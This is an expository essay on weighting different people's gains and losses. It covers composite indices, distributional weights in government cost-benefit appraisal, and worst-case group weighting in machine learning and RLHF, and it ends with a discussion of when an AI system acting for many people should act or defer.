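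An index's stated weights may not show how much each dimension influences the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) compared the stated weights in existing indices with a statistical measure of each variable's importance. The two hardly ever matched, because the variables were correlated and some varied more than others. For example, if health scores range only from 0.75 to 0.85 and income scores from 0.3 to 0.9, income will decide most comparisons in an equally weighted average.

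All of these tests take the list of dimensions as given. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) note that building an index requires judgement in selecting indicators, as well as in setting weights and treating missing data. A new dimension can undo rankings that no change in the existing weights could reverse. If we added a fourth dimension to the HDI, unrelated to the other three, we would expect it to contradict about half of the comparisons that now hold under all weights. The share of comparisons that hold under all weights would then fall from 70 per cent to about 35 per cent.

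## Ranges of distributional weights in public cost-benefit appraisal

Governments often judge a road, a flood barrier or a safety rule by cost-benefit appraisal, which expresses its effects on people in money and adds them up. Distributional weights in this method apply to people, as in Sen's model, rather than to aspects of life. A common formula bases each person's weight on income and on ε, the elasticity of marginal utility. An analyst who is unsure about ε can apply the intersection rule to a range of values, approving a project only if it does more good than harm at every value.

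### Adding up gains and losses in money

Analysts usually measure a gain by the most a person would pay for it, and a loss by the least the person would accept as compensation. They convert future amounts to present values and subtract total costs from total benefits. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls the result the "net present social value". If it is positive, the winners could in theory compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor and Hicks proposed this test, which does not require the winners to actually pay the compensation.

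The standard method counts a dollar the same whoever receives it (Cordes, 2026). Equal weights on money usually mean unequal weights on welfare, so this method does not avoid comparing people. Suppose cleaner air does Ann and Ben equal good. Ann earns £15,000 and would pay £50 a year for it, while Ben earns £60,000 and would pay £200. Ben's benefit then counts four times as much as Ann's. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) defends weights as a correction for this bias.

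The usual weight is

w = (reference income / person's income)^ε

where the reference is typically the national median. The table gives the weights for people with half and twice the reference income.

| ε | Half the reference income | Twice the reference income | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |

If the reference income is £30,000 and ε is 1, Ann's £50 and Ben's £200 both become £100. A different reference income would multiply every weight by the same factor, so the same projects would pass.

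The formula is accurate only for small changes, because the weight falls as a person's income rises. If ε is 1 and Ann's income doubles to £30,000, her weight falls from 2 to 1. Applying a weight of 2 to the whole £15,000 gain values it at £30,000, but weighting each extra pound according to the income she has reached values it at about £20,800.

### Three projects

The table shows three projects that affect people at half and at twice the reference income. Amounts are in millions of pounds, and the last four columns give the net total.

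| Project | Poorer group | Richer group | Unweighted | ε = 1 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | +10 | −18 | −8 | +11 | +19.6 | +35.5 |
| Runway | −3 | +10 | +7 | −1 | −4.1 | −9.5 |
| Tram line | +10 | −80 | −70 | −20 | −3.9 | +20 |

The clinic passes and the runway fails at every ε from 1 to 2, although unweighted totals would reverse both results. The clinic fails only if ε is below about 0.42, and the runway passes only if ε is below about 0.87. The tram line breaks even at ε = 1.5, where a pound counts eight times as much for the poorer group as for the richer one. It fails below that value and passes above it, so the range leaves it undecided.

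Even a range of 1 to 2 for ε allows the poorer group's pound to count for anything from 4 to 16 times the richer group's. A project that gives the poorer group £10m is therefore undecided if it costs the richer group between £40m and £160m. The same range of ε would leave fewer projects undecided if the two groups' incomes were closer.

Checking only the two ends of the range is not always enough. Suppose a fourth project brings £4m to people at half the reference income and £35m to people at twice that income, but costs people at the reference income £24m. Its weighted total is £1.5m when ε is 1 and £0.75m when ε is 2, but −£0.3m when ε is 1.5. Checking the ends was enough in Sen's model, but it isn't here because the weights for ε = 1.5 are not a weighted average of those for 1 and 2. The problem can't arise if everyone below some income gains and everyone above it loses, or the reverse,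 because the total then changes sign at most once as ε rises.

### What governments advise

British, American and German guidance have all included weights based on income, but each uses a single value of ε.

| Guidance | ε | What analysts vary or compare |
|---|---|---|
| UK Green Book, 2026 | 1.3 | Weighted and unweighted totals, and optionally the group's income |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 (withdrawn in 2025) | 1.4 | Weights optional |
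| German handbook on environmental costs, 2025 | 1, implied by its example | Two rates of time preference |

In the UK, analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A group's weight is then the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. Analysts must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. The Green Book suggests a sensitivity test for uncertainty about the group's income, but not specifically for ε. However, it advises analysts to stress-test uncertain assumptions in general and to calculate "switching values", at which an option stops being value for money. An analyst could therefore report that the tram line's switching value for ε is 1.5.

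An unweighted total sets ε at 0, so showing it beside a weighted total is not the same as using a range. With ε at 0 and 1.3, the two totals lead to different conclusions about the clinic and the runway, which the range from 1 to 2 settles. Both totals lead to rejecting the tram line, which remains undecided under that range.

The results also depend on how analysts define the groups. Suppose a district has five households, three with half the national median income and two with twice the national median. The district's median is then half the national one, so the British formula gives all five households a weight of 2.46 if the analyst treats them as one group. If the analyst separated the two richer households, their weight would be 0.41.

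The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules that federal agencies follow when they analyze proposed regulations. Agencies already had to consider distributional effects before the 2023 revision of these rules, but *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel 2024) reports that most did so briefly or not at all. In November 2023, OMB revised its guidance, Circular A-4, and gave agencies a weighting formula for the first time. The formula compared a group's median income with the US median and set ε at 1.4. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025).

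The formula did not apply to reductions in the risk of death, which agencies value equally for rich and poor. Equal values already act as a kind of weight. If willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income, valuing everyone's safety equally gives the same result as weighting willingness to pay with ε = 1. If willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with income, equal values imply a lower ε.

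Agencies had to follow the revised circular for proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and for other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. On 8 April, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of the related Circular A-94 on federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

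*Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) sets out the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany's environment agency recommends, which covers damage across the world. Damage is weighted by the ratio of average incomes, so a euro of damage counts ten times as much in a country where incomes are a tenth as high, which implies that ε is 1. The factor would be 25 if ε were 1.4 and 100 if it were 2, so the choice of ε matters much more between countries than it usually does within one. The method ignores income differences within Germany.

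The agency uses German income as the reference, so it values the damage as if the whole world were as rich as Germany. People compare the resulting figure with the cost of cutting emissions. That comparison makes sense if Germans with average incomes bear the cost, since their weight is 1.

Eser and colleagues recommend two values for the weight on future generations. If future welfare counts as much as present welfare, a tonne emitted in 2025 costs €990. If the weight on welfare falls by 1 per cent a year, so that welfare in 60 years counts for only 55 per cent as much, the cost is €345. Analysts should test their results with both figures. A measure that cuts emissions for €200 a tonne passes at both, while one that costs €600 passes only at €990.

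A range of ε would be harder to apply to these climate figures than to a local project. A higher ε gives more weight to damage in poor countries, but less weight to future damage if people will be richer by then. The cost per tonne could therefore rise or fall.

### Estimates of ε

Economists have estimated ε from people's reported satisfaction at different incomes, from how much they will pay to avoid risks, and from how steeply tax rates rise with income, among other things. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* describes a range of plausible values. The 2003 Green Book assumed 1.0, Layard and colleagues estimated 1.3 in 2008, and Groom and Maddison estimated 1.5 in 2018 by combining several techniques. At 1.3, the tram line has a weighted loss of £7.9m, and at 1.5 it breaks even.

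Daniel Acland and David Greenberg combined estimates of ε in a meta-analysis. Pooling studies reduces the effect of random errors in any one of them, but the methods do not all measure the same thing. Choices about risk show how one person values money at different incomes, and applying the result to two people with different incomes requires the interpersonal comparison that Robbins rejected. Tax rates reflect how a society already treats rich and poor, which may be unjust. An average across methods therefore depends partly on how many studies used each one.

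The British government sets ε at 1.3 for weighting people's gains today, but HM Treasury assumes 1.0 when comparing present and future benefits. If average income doubles in 35 years, which requires growth of about 2 per cent a year, an extra pound then counts for half as much as one today, before any other reason for discounting. Today, a pound for someone with twice the median income counts for 0.41 times as much as a pound for someone on the median. The two values could be consistent if inequality between people matters more than inequality between periods, though this would need a separate argument.

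### Wasteful transfers and the tax system

The economist Arnold Harberger objected that distributional weights can justify very wasteful transfers. Suppose a government takes £100 from someone with twice the reference income to help someone with half of it, and part of the money is lost along the way. The weighted total still rises if the recipient receives more than £25 when ε is 1, £14 when it is 1.4, or £6 when it is 2. If the first person has five times the reference income and the second has a third of it, just over £2 is enough when ε is 1.4.

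Someone who believes that a pound does 16 times as much good for the poorer person can accept such losses if there is no better way to help, but the objection is stronger if there is. Suppose that taxes and benefits can move money between the two groups in the example, but that half of it is lost. The government could then give the poorer group £10m at a cost of £20m to the richer group, instead of the £80m that the tram line costs. This is better for the richer group and no worse for the poorer one, so we can reject the tram line without knowing ε. The comparison does not rule out the clinic, which gives the poorer group the same £10m at a cost of £18m.

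The same tax system could also make the runway acceptable. If the government built it and taxed the richer group £6m to compensate the poorer group for its £3m loss, the richer group would still be £4m better off. The combined plan passes for every ε, although the runway alone fails at every value from 1 to 2. The combined result holds only if the government actually pays the compensation.

Many economists conclude that project appraisal should ignore distribution and leave it to the tax system. Hemel describes two versions of the argument. Hylland and Zeckhauser, and also Shavell, assume that the government has already set taxes at the best level, so a little more redistribution would discourage work and do about as much harm as good. Kaplow argues that if regulators redistribute more than the legislature wants, the legislature can reverse the effect by changing taxes.

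Critics reply that the cheaper transfer that makes the tram line look wasteful may not be politically feasible. Fennell and McAdams point out that some political arrangements let regulators redistribute without the legislature undoing it. For example, a US president who cannot get a tax bill through Congress may still be able to direct agencies and veto attempts to reverse their work. Liscow and Pershing argue that voters are more willing to accept redistribution by means other than taxes.

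The tax argument is weakest for climate damage, because no government can tax Germans and compensate everyone harmed by their emissions. Eser and colleagues say weights would be unnecessary if those responsible compensated the victims immediately, but they consider this unrealistic between regions and over time.

Hemel argues that even if regulators should consider distribution, they must count the costs of redistribution as well as its benefits. A rule that helps poorer people at the expense of richer ones reduces the reward for earning more, much as an income tax does. People may then work less and pay less tax. Economists call the resulting loss of resources "deadweight loss", and the 2023 circular did not mention it.

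In Hemel's example, a new rule for oil refineries costs one person $8 and gives another $2 in benefits. The first person spends $80,000 a year and pays tax at 40 per cent on earnings of $100,000, while the second earns nothing and spends $20,000. The unweighted total is −$6. With a weight of 1 for the poorer person and ε at 1.4, the richer person's weight is 0.144, so the weighted total is 2 − 8 × 0.144 = 0.85 and the rule passes.

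We can include the deadweight loss by using the figures from Hemel's example of a tax rise. The richer person responds to the rule by earning $5 less, which reduces tax revenue by $2. If the two people share this loss equally, the poorer person's gain falls to $1 and the richer person's loss rises to $9. Earning less does not itself make the richer person noticeably worse off, because it comes with more leisure. The weighted total is now 1 − 9 × 0.144, or about −0.3, so the rule fails.

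Including the deadweight loss raises the break-even value of ε from 1 to about 1.58, and the rule passes only above that value. A range from 1 to 2 therefore leaves the result undecided, whereas without the loss the rule would pass at every value above 1. An analyst who varies only ε may be too confident about a project if the weighted totals leave out an important cost.

Not all redistribution discourages work. A rule that let airlines put seats closer together would lower fares but make flights less comfortable for tall people, who earn more on average. It would therefore tend to help poorer people at the expense of richer ones, without weakening the incentive to earn, because earning more does not make anyone taller. Hemel notes that real examples of such rules are hard to find.

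The 2023 weights also met strong opposition from specialists. Harberger signed a letter in which all past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two recent editors of its journal opposed the weights. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the government's own peer reviewers thought the proposed changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised.

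### When local weights lead in a circle

Factors other than income might affect how much priority a person deserves. In 2016, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed that analysts choose welfare weights directly when they evaluate taxes, without first stating an overall goal. For example, analysts might give more weight to people who have already paid a lot of tax, or count only people below the poverty line. A small tax reform is then desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

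*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher 2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) showed that this freedom can produce contradictions. Suppose, for example, that four tax policies raise the same revenue, and that welfare is measured in money, after allowing for the effort of working. An evaluator wants to reward work, so Ann's weight is 2 when she works full-time and 1 when part-time. Ben's weight is always 1.

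| Policy | Ann's work | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Full-time | 10 | 10 |
| Q | Full-time | 11 | 8.5 |
| R | Part-time | 11 | 8.5 |
| S | Part-time | 10 | 10 |

1. Q is better than P, because Ann's gain of 1 counts for 2 and Ben loses 1.5.
2. R is as good as Q, because both people are equally well off in each.
3. S is better than R, because Ben's gain of 1.5 exceeds Ann's loss, which now counts for only 1.
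4. P is as good as S, because both people are again equally well off in each.

The evaluator has returned to the starting point after two improvements and no setbacks. Each judgement seems reasonable, but no consistent ranking of the four policies can include them all. The problem arises even if the evaluator uses the weights only for small changes, because we could divide each move into small reforms.

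Sher proves that cycles of this kind arise if and only if the weights lack a utilitarian structure. In the example, a utilitarian weight for Ann could depend on her welfare but not separately on her hours. The move from R to S would then exactly reverse the move from P to Q, and the cycle would disappear.

Weights based on ε avoid the problem if the income measure is a good measure of welfare, because for each ε they come from a single function of income that we can add up across people. But official formulas use money income, which ignores the effort of earning it. If Ann is equally well off working full-time or part-time but earns more full-time, her weight changes with her hours, and a similar cycle is possible.

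Sher argues that an analyst needs weights for more than the current tax system. If the weights favour a reform, the analyst will want to look for further reforms, and so must compare several policies. Someone who understands why one person deserves more weight than another can apply the same reasons to other tax systems.

A range of weights can still produce an intransitive ranking, because the intersection rule guarantees transitivity only if each ranking it combines is transitive. Sher suggests starting instead from an overall objective, such as a mixture of total welfare and respect for people's claims to what they earn. This gives a consistent ranking, but it may violate the Pareto principle by favouring a policy that makes everyone worse off if that policy is sufficiently fairer.

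## Machine learning objectives and AI systems that serve many people

Developers who train one machine learning model for many people must also weigh some people's gains against others' losses. A change in training may make a speech recogniser better with one accent and worse with another. Standard training minimises the average error over the examples, so it uses one exact weighting. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained models against sets of weights. These sets resemble Sen's, but the training methods use them to pick a single model, whereas Sen's rule may leave two options unranked.

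### Two models and three groups

A model's loss measures how badly it does on a set of examples, so lower is better. Suppose a developer can choose between two models that serve three groups.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

A's advantages for groups 1 and 2 add up to 0.3, and B's advantage for group 3 is 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, so with k = 2 the intersection rule leaves the models unranked.

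Worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), scores each model by its loss under the admissible weighting that is worst for it. If k = 2 and the weights add up to 1, that weighting is 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for both models. The weighted loss is 0.475 for A and 0.45 for B, so DRO ranks B above A, although the weight set alone does not rank the two models.

Worst-case training never reverses a ranking given by the intersection rule. If one model has a lower loss than another under every weighting, its highest loss is lower too. In this example, both rules favour A when k is below 1.5. Above 1.5, the intersection rule gives no ranking and worst-case training favours B.

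Like the worst-case rule for welfare, worst-case training is sensitive to the baseline. Suppose that 0.3 of group 3's loss comes from mislabelled examples that no model could get right. If the developer subtracts this amount, group 3's losses become 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The worst-case loss is then 0.325 for A and 0.36 for B, so worst-case training selects A. The intersection rule still does not rank the models.

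### Updating the weights and the model in turn

In practice, developers cannot list every possible model and compare their losses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that adjusts the weights and the model together. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
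2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, taking a larger step if the group's weight is higher.

Updating the weights on all three groups for model A at once, starting from equal weights and with a step size of 1, gives new weights of about 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. If the model did not improve for group 3, further rounds would move nearly all the weight to that group.

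The algorithm allows any non-negative weights that add up to 1, so there is no bound k. The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the algorithm minimises the highest group loss. With the same set of weights, the intersection rule would give only the Pareto ranking of models by their group losses.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue works for most examples. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on new examples for the group with the lowest accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

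| Task | Standard training | Equal group weights | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour in photographs | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Worst-case training raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But it worked well only when the researchers stopped the models from fitting the training examples perfectly. A model that fits them all has almost no loss for any group, so changing the groups' weights has almost no effect. Without this precaution, worst-case training on the hair-colour task reached 41.1 per cent accuracy for the worst group, no better than standard training.

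Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, a developer could reach the worst-case solution by using one weighting throughout. This may fail for neural networks. In their counterexample, the worst-case solution has a highest group loss of 0.6, while every model that is best under some single weighting has a highest group loss of 1. The worst-case solution is therefore a compromise that fails Levi's test of being best under at least one weighting.

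### Weights for an unknown mix of users

Worst-case training can also use a narrower set of weights. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) studied federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Standard methods weight each source by the amount of data it supplies. Those amounts may depend on whose phones are charging or connected to the internet, so the weights can differ from the mix of people who will use the model. Mohri and colleagues instead train for the worst case over any set of weights the developer chooses. As with Sen's weight set, adding averages of the weightings already in the set makes no difference.

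In their simplest example, a model must estimate the probability that a label is 1. The label is always 1 for the first client and is 1 half the time for the second. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The table adds a row for k = 2 to their two cases.

| Training method | Stated probability | First client's loss | Second client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
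| Equal weights | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Worst case, k = 2 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Worst case, any weights | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mohri and colleagues point out that training with equal weights leaves the highest client loss about 0.14 above its achievable minimum. But removing this excess raises the first client's loss by 0.41, which is 2.8 times the reduction in the second client's loss. An evaluator with k = 2 would therefore rank the equal-weights model above the one trained to minimize the highest loss over all possible weights. Limiting the range of weights during training gives a compromise between the two models.

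Their experiments allowed any weights. In one, a model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The training data included 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Worst-case training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6 to 71.5 per cent and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent.

The two changes are about equal when we compare groups, but they affect very different numbers of people. In a population with the same proportions, the model would classify about 8 more people with doctorates correctly and about 656 fewer of the others. The change would be justified only if a correct prediction for someone with a doctorate mattered more than 80 times as much as one for anyone else. A modest range of weights on groups can therefore imply an extreme range of weights on individuals.

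Improving accuracy for the worst group does not always lower overall accuracy. On a clothing-recognition task, the same method raised accuracy for the hardest class from 71.2 to 74.5 per cent and also slightly raised overall accuracy.

The range of weights in this work mostly represents ignorance about who will use the model, not disagreement about whose errors matter more. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) likewise treats each client's true share as unknown and possibly different from its share of the data. Usage records could narrow this range, but not show whether an error is worse for one user than for another.

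### Language models with more than one reward

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer they prefer. The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its original behaviour. If people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences, and larger groups have more influence on the average.

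In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn a separate reward model for each group, without knowing in advance which users belong to it. They assign each user to the reward model that best fits that user's comparisons, refit the models, and repeat. In their tests, all the assignments were correct after four rounds. They then tune the language model, at each step, for whichever group has the lowest expected reward. They take this maximin objective from social choice theory, citing Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

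The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the tuned model's answers over those of the original.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups than two of the three alternatives. Compared with the third, its win rate was 16 points higher for the second group and 0.3 points lower for the first. If win rates measure how much each group benefits, the intersection rule would also rank it first for any k up to at least 50. These results therefore do not test cases where the two rules rank the options differently. The evidence is also weak, because the evaluation used only 50 prompts and chance alone could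 easily move a win rate by seven points.

Comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward, but maximin also requires reward levels that can be compared across groups. The developer therefore has to set a common zero point. The developer could measure each group's reward relative to the original model's answers, but this assumes that the original model served all groups equally well.

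*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly, using updates much like those of Sagawa and colleagues. In tests on opinion data from different countries, it significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups.

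Prediction losses depend on how much a group's members agree, though not on a zero point. If a group splits evenly over a pair of answers, no model can reduce its loss on that pair below 0.69. If 90 per cent of another group choose the same answer, the minimum is 0.33. The training method may then keep giving weight to the divided group even when it cannot reduce that group's loss any further. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and also explore a mixture of worst-case and standard training.

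Their method gives the language model the user's group as an input, so different groups can receive different answers. This removes much of the conflict when the answers are private, but it cannot help when everyone must share the same output, such as a summary of a public consultation.

### Choosing weights while the model writes

Later work uses worst-case weights in other parts of the process. *MPO* (2025) combines preferences after training, and describes maximin training as a generalisation of RLHF with fixed weights. *TPO* (2026) builds on worst-case group weights to make DPO more reliable when users' preferences differ from those in the training data.

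Other methods apply the weights only when the model generates an answer. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines several tuned models using weights supplied in advance. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) also lets developers change the weights without retraining. It outperformed five other such methods on a combination of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also reduced toxicity by 47 per cent compared with a simpler way of selecting answers.

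*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts the weights to each passage. The weights apply to objectives such as helpfulness and safety rather than to people, as in an index of human development. The method generates 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and estimates how well each would serve every objective. It then computes the least favourable weights and adds the continuation with the highest weighted score. A setting controls how far the weights may concentrate on the weakest objective, much as k does in Sen's model.

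Suppose there are three continuations with these scores:

| Continuation | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| p | 8 | 4 |
| q | 5 | 5 |
| r | 4 | 8 |

A simpler rule, which picks the continuation with the highest minimum score, selects q. But with k = 2, q ranks below both p and r, since each gains 3 points on one objective and loses only 1 on the other. Under Son and colleagues' method, equal weights are the least favourable because the method allows for a random choice between p and r. It therefore selects p or r, which each score 6 at equal weights, against 5 for q. The intersection rule would also exclude q, but would not choose between p and r.

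With GPT-4o as the judge, the adaptive method beat the original model on the weaker of helpfulness and harmlessness in 59.1 per cent of cases, compared with 57.6 per cent for equal weights. Adapting the weights therefore helped little here, but it increased the time needed by less than 4.5 per cent. The adaptive method did better than equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

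Worst-case methods can also deal with uncertainty about the preferences themselves. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows the probability that people prefer one answer to another to differ from the recorded probability, and does not consider group weights. It argues that more data are unlikely to remove this uncertainty, because people's judgements are subjective and change over time.

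### What comparisons reveal about the weights

None of these methods shows how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's. The usual way to get strengths of preference from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people choose with some randomness and choose more consistently when the difference is larger. The probability that person i prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−βᵢ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]))

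where βᵢ measures how consistently person i responds to a given difference in utility.

Suppose Ann chooses x over y 88 per cent of the time, and Ben chooses y over x 73 per cent of the time. In the model, β times Ann's gain from x is then 2, and β times Ben's loss is 1. But we can't tell from these choices whether Ann and Ben have the same β. If they do, Ann gains twice as much as Ben loses. If Ben's β is half of Ann's, perhaps because he reads the answers less carefully, his loss is as large as her gain.

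The common unit therefore comes from assuming equal noise, which developers do implicitly when they fit one model to everybody's answers. We can relax this assumption by letting β differ between people within a range. If one person's β may be up to 1.5 times the other's, Ann's gain is between 1.33 and 3 times Ben's loss, so x still ranks above y. If the factor may exceed 2, the pair is unranked. A bound on differences in noise thus acts as a comparability bound k. Researchers could estimate part of it by asking people the same question twice, which would show how consistent people are, but not whether inconsistency comes from carelessness or from weak preferences.

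### How far the average can fall short

Even if everyone has the same β, pooled comparisons may not identify the option with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the shortfall by "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible. The paper assumes that everyone has the same β and that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

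To illustrate their main argument, suppose β = 4.6, which means people choose their worst possible option over their best only 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 19 per cent of users value option a at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81 per cent value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose a, but the majority reject it only 61 per cent of the time because they hardly care. As a result, a wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other options are also evenly split.

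Option a has an average utility of about 0.19, and each of the others has 0.08. But if each user makes only one comparison, the data look the same whichever option has the higher average. A method therefore has to guess which option it is, and with many options it will nearly always guess wrong.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

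(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. The limit rises with β. If people answered with perfect consistency, their choices would reveal only the order of their preferences, as in Arrow's framework. Some randomness helps because it carries information about strength.

With several comparisons from each user, a more sophisticated method might be able to identify the minority. But the same limit applies to any method that is unlikely to choose an option that loses a majority vote against each of the others. This includes most standard voting rules and RLHF.

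Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit. It looks for a way of answering that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse. If training can change the language model by any amount, RLHF's distortion at β = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. The same results hold for DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

In practice, developers limit how far tuning can move a model from its original behaviour. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose that users have these utilities:

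| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When 99 per cent of the answers shown to users are c, options a and b are compared mostly with c and usually lose. Option b wins 4.9 per cent of the time and a wins 4.6 per cent, because b's few supporters are so consistent. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward. If the original model almost never produces c and tuning cannot change this, RLHF shifts the model towards b, which has an average utility of 0.04, although a would give 0.21. Direct comparisons between a and b would have revealed the mistake, since a wins 70 per cent of them, but the data contain hardly any. Nash learning uses such comparisons and would favour a.

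RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for some ways of selecting the pairs. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes can have similar problems, because they fit the same kind of model. All these figures are worst cases and do not measure how much utility deployed systems lose. They also concern only average utility, and the paper leaves open how to measure fairness.

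### Must an AI have one utility function?

Some writers argue that an AI acting for many people needs an exact weighting, however hard it is to find. The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It argues that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may choose an option that everybody thinks is worse than an available alternative.

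The argument assumes that the AI's preferences are complete. Danan and colleagues showed that Harsanyi's other conditions allow a set of weighted sums, with one option ranked above another only when every sum agrees. An AI that followed this intersection rule would never rank an option above one that everybody preferred, so the risk of choosing something worse for everyone is no reason to require a single weighting. The AI would still have to avoid the sequences of choices that can lead any agent with an incomplete ranking to a loss.

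An AI system that changes people's weights from topic to topic can rank one option above another that everyone prefers, as an example from the discussion below the essay shows. Suppose Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Because each disease mostly affects one sex, the AI doubles Bob's weight for prostate cancer and Alice's for breast cancer. Prostate cancer then scores 210 and breast cancer 180, although both people prefer the cure for breast cancer. The intersection rule avoids this mistake because each weighting gives a person the same weight for both options.

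The essay must also address "utility monsters", people who would gain far more from resources than anybody else. One reply in the discussion is that the AI can multiply such a person's utility by a small number. The theorem permits this because it allows any positive weights, but this also means that it does not protect anyone from receiving a very low weight.

Another commenter imagines two agents, one who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one who wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of success. An AI that must leave neither worse off than if they fought would have to prefer a coin toss to giving either one a certain victory, and this preference conflicts with expected utility theory. Under the intersection rule, the coin toss ranks above fighting because it gives each agent a 50 per cent chance. When k is above 1, the coin toss is unranked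 against a certain victory for either agent, so the AI may toss the coin without ranking it above both certain victories.

### Acting, asking and deferring

An AI system could use the intersection rule to decide when it may act alone. Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a block of flats, and its designers have chosen k = 2. Warmer mornings would bring the residents total gains of 9 units and total losses of 3. This is a net gain under every admissible weighting, so the assistant makes the change. Leaving the heating on later would bring gains of 5 and losses of 4, which is a net gain under some admissible weightings and a net loss under others. The assistant could then ask the residents, leave the decision to a person, or follow a procedure everyone accepted beforehand, such as a vote.

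Methods that adjust weights while a model writes could provide the scores for such a test. The system would compare its candidate answers at the extreme weightings and discard any that ranked below another at all of them. If one answer ranked above all the rest, the system could give it. If several remained, the system could ask which consideration mattered more, or offer more than one answer.

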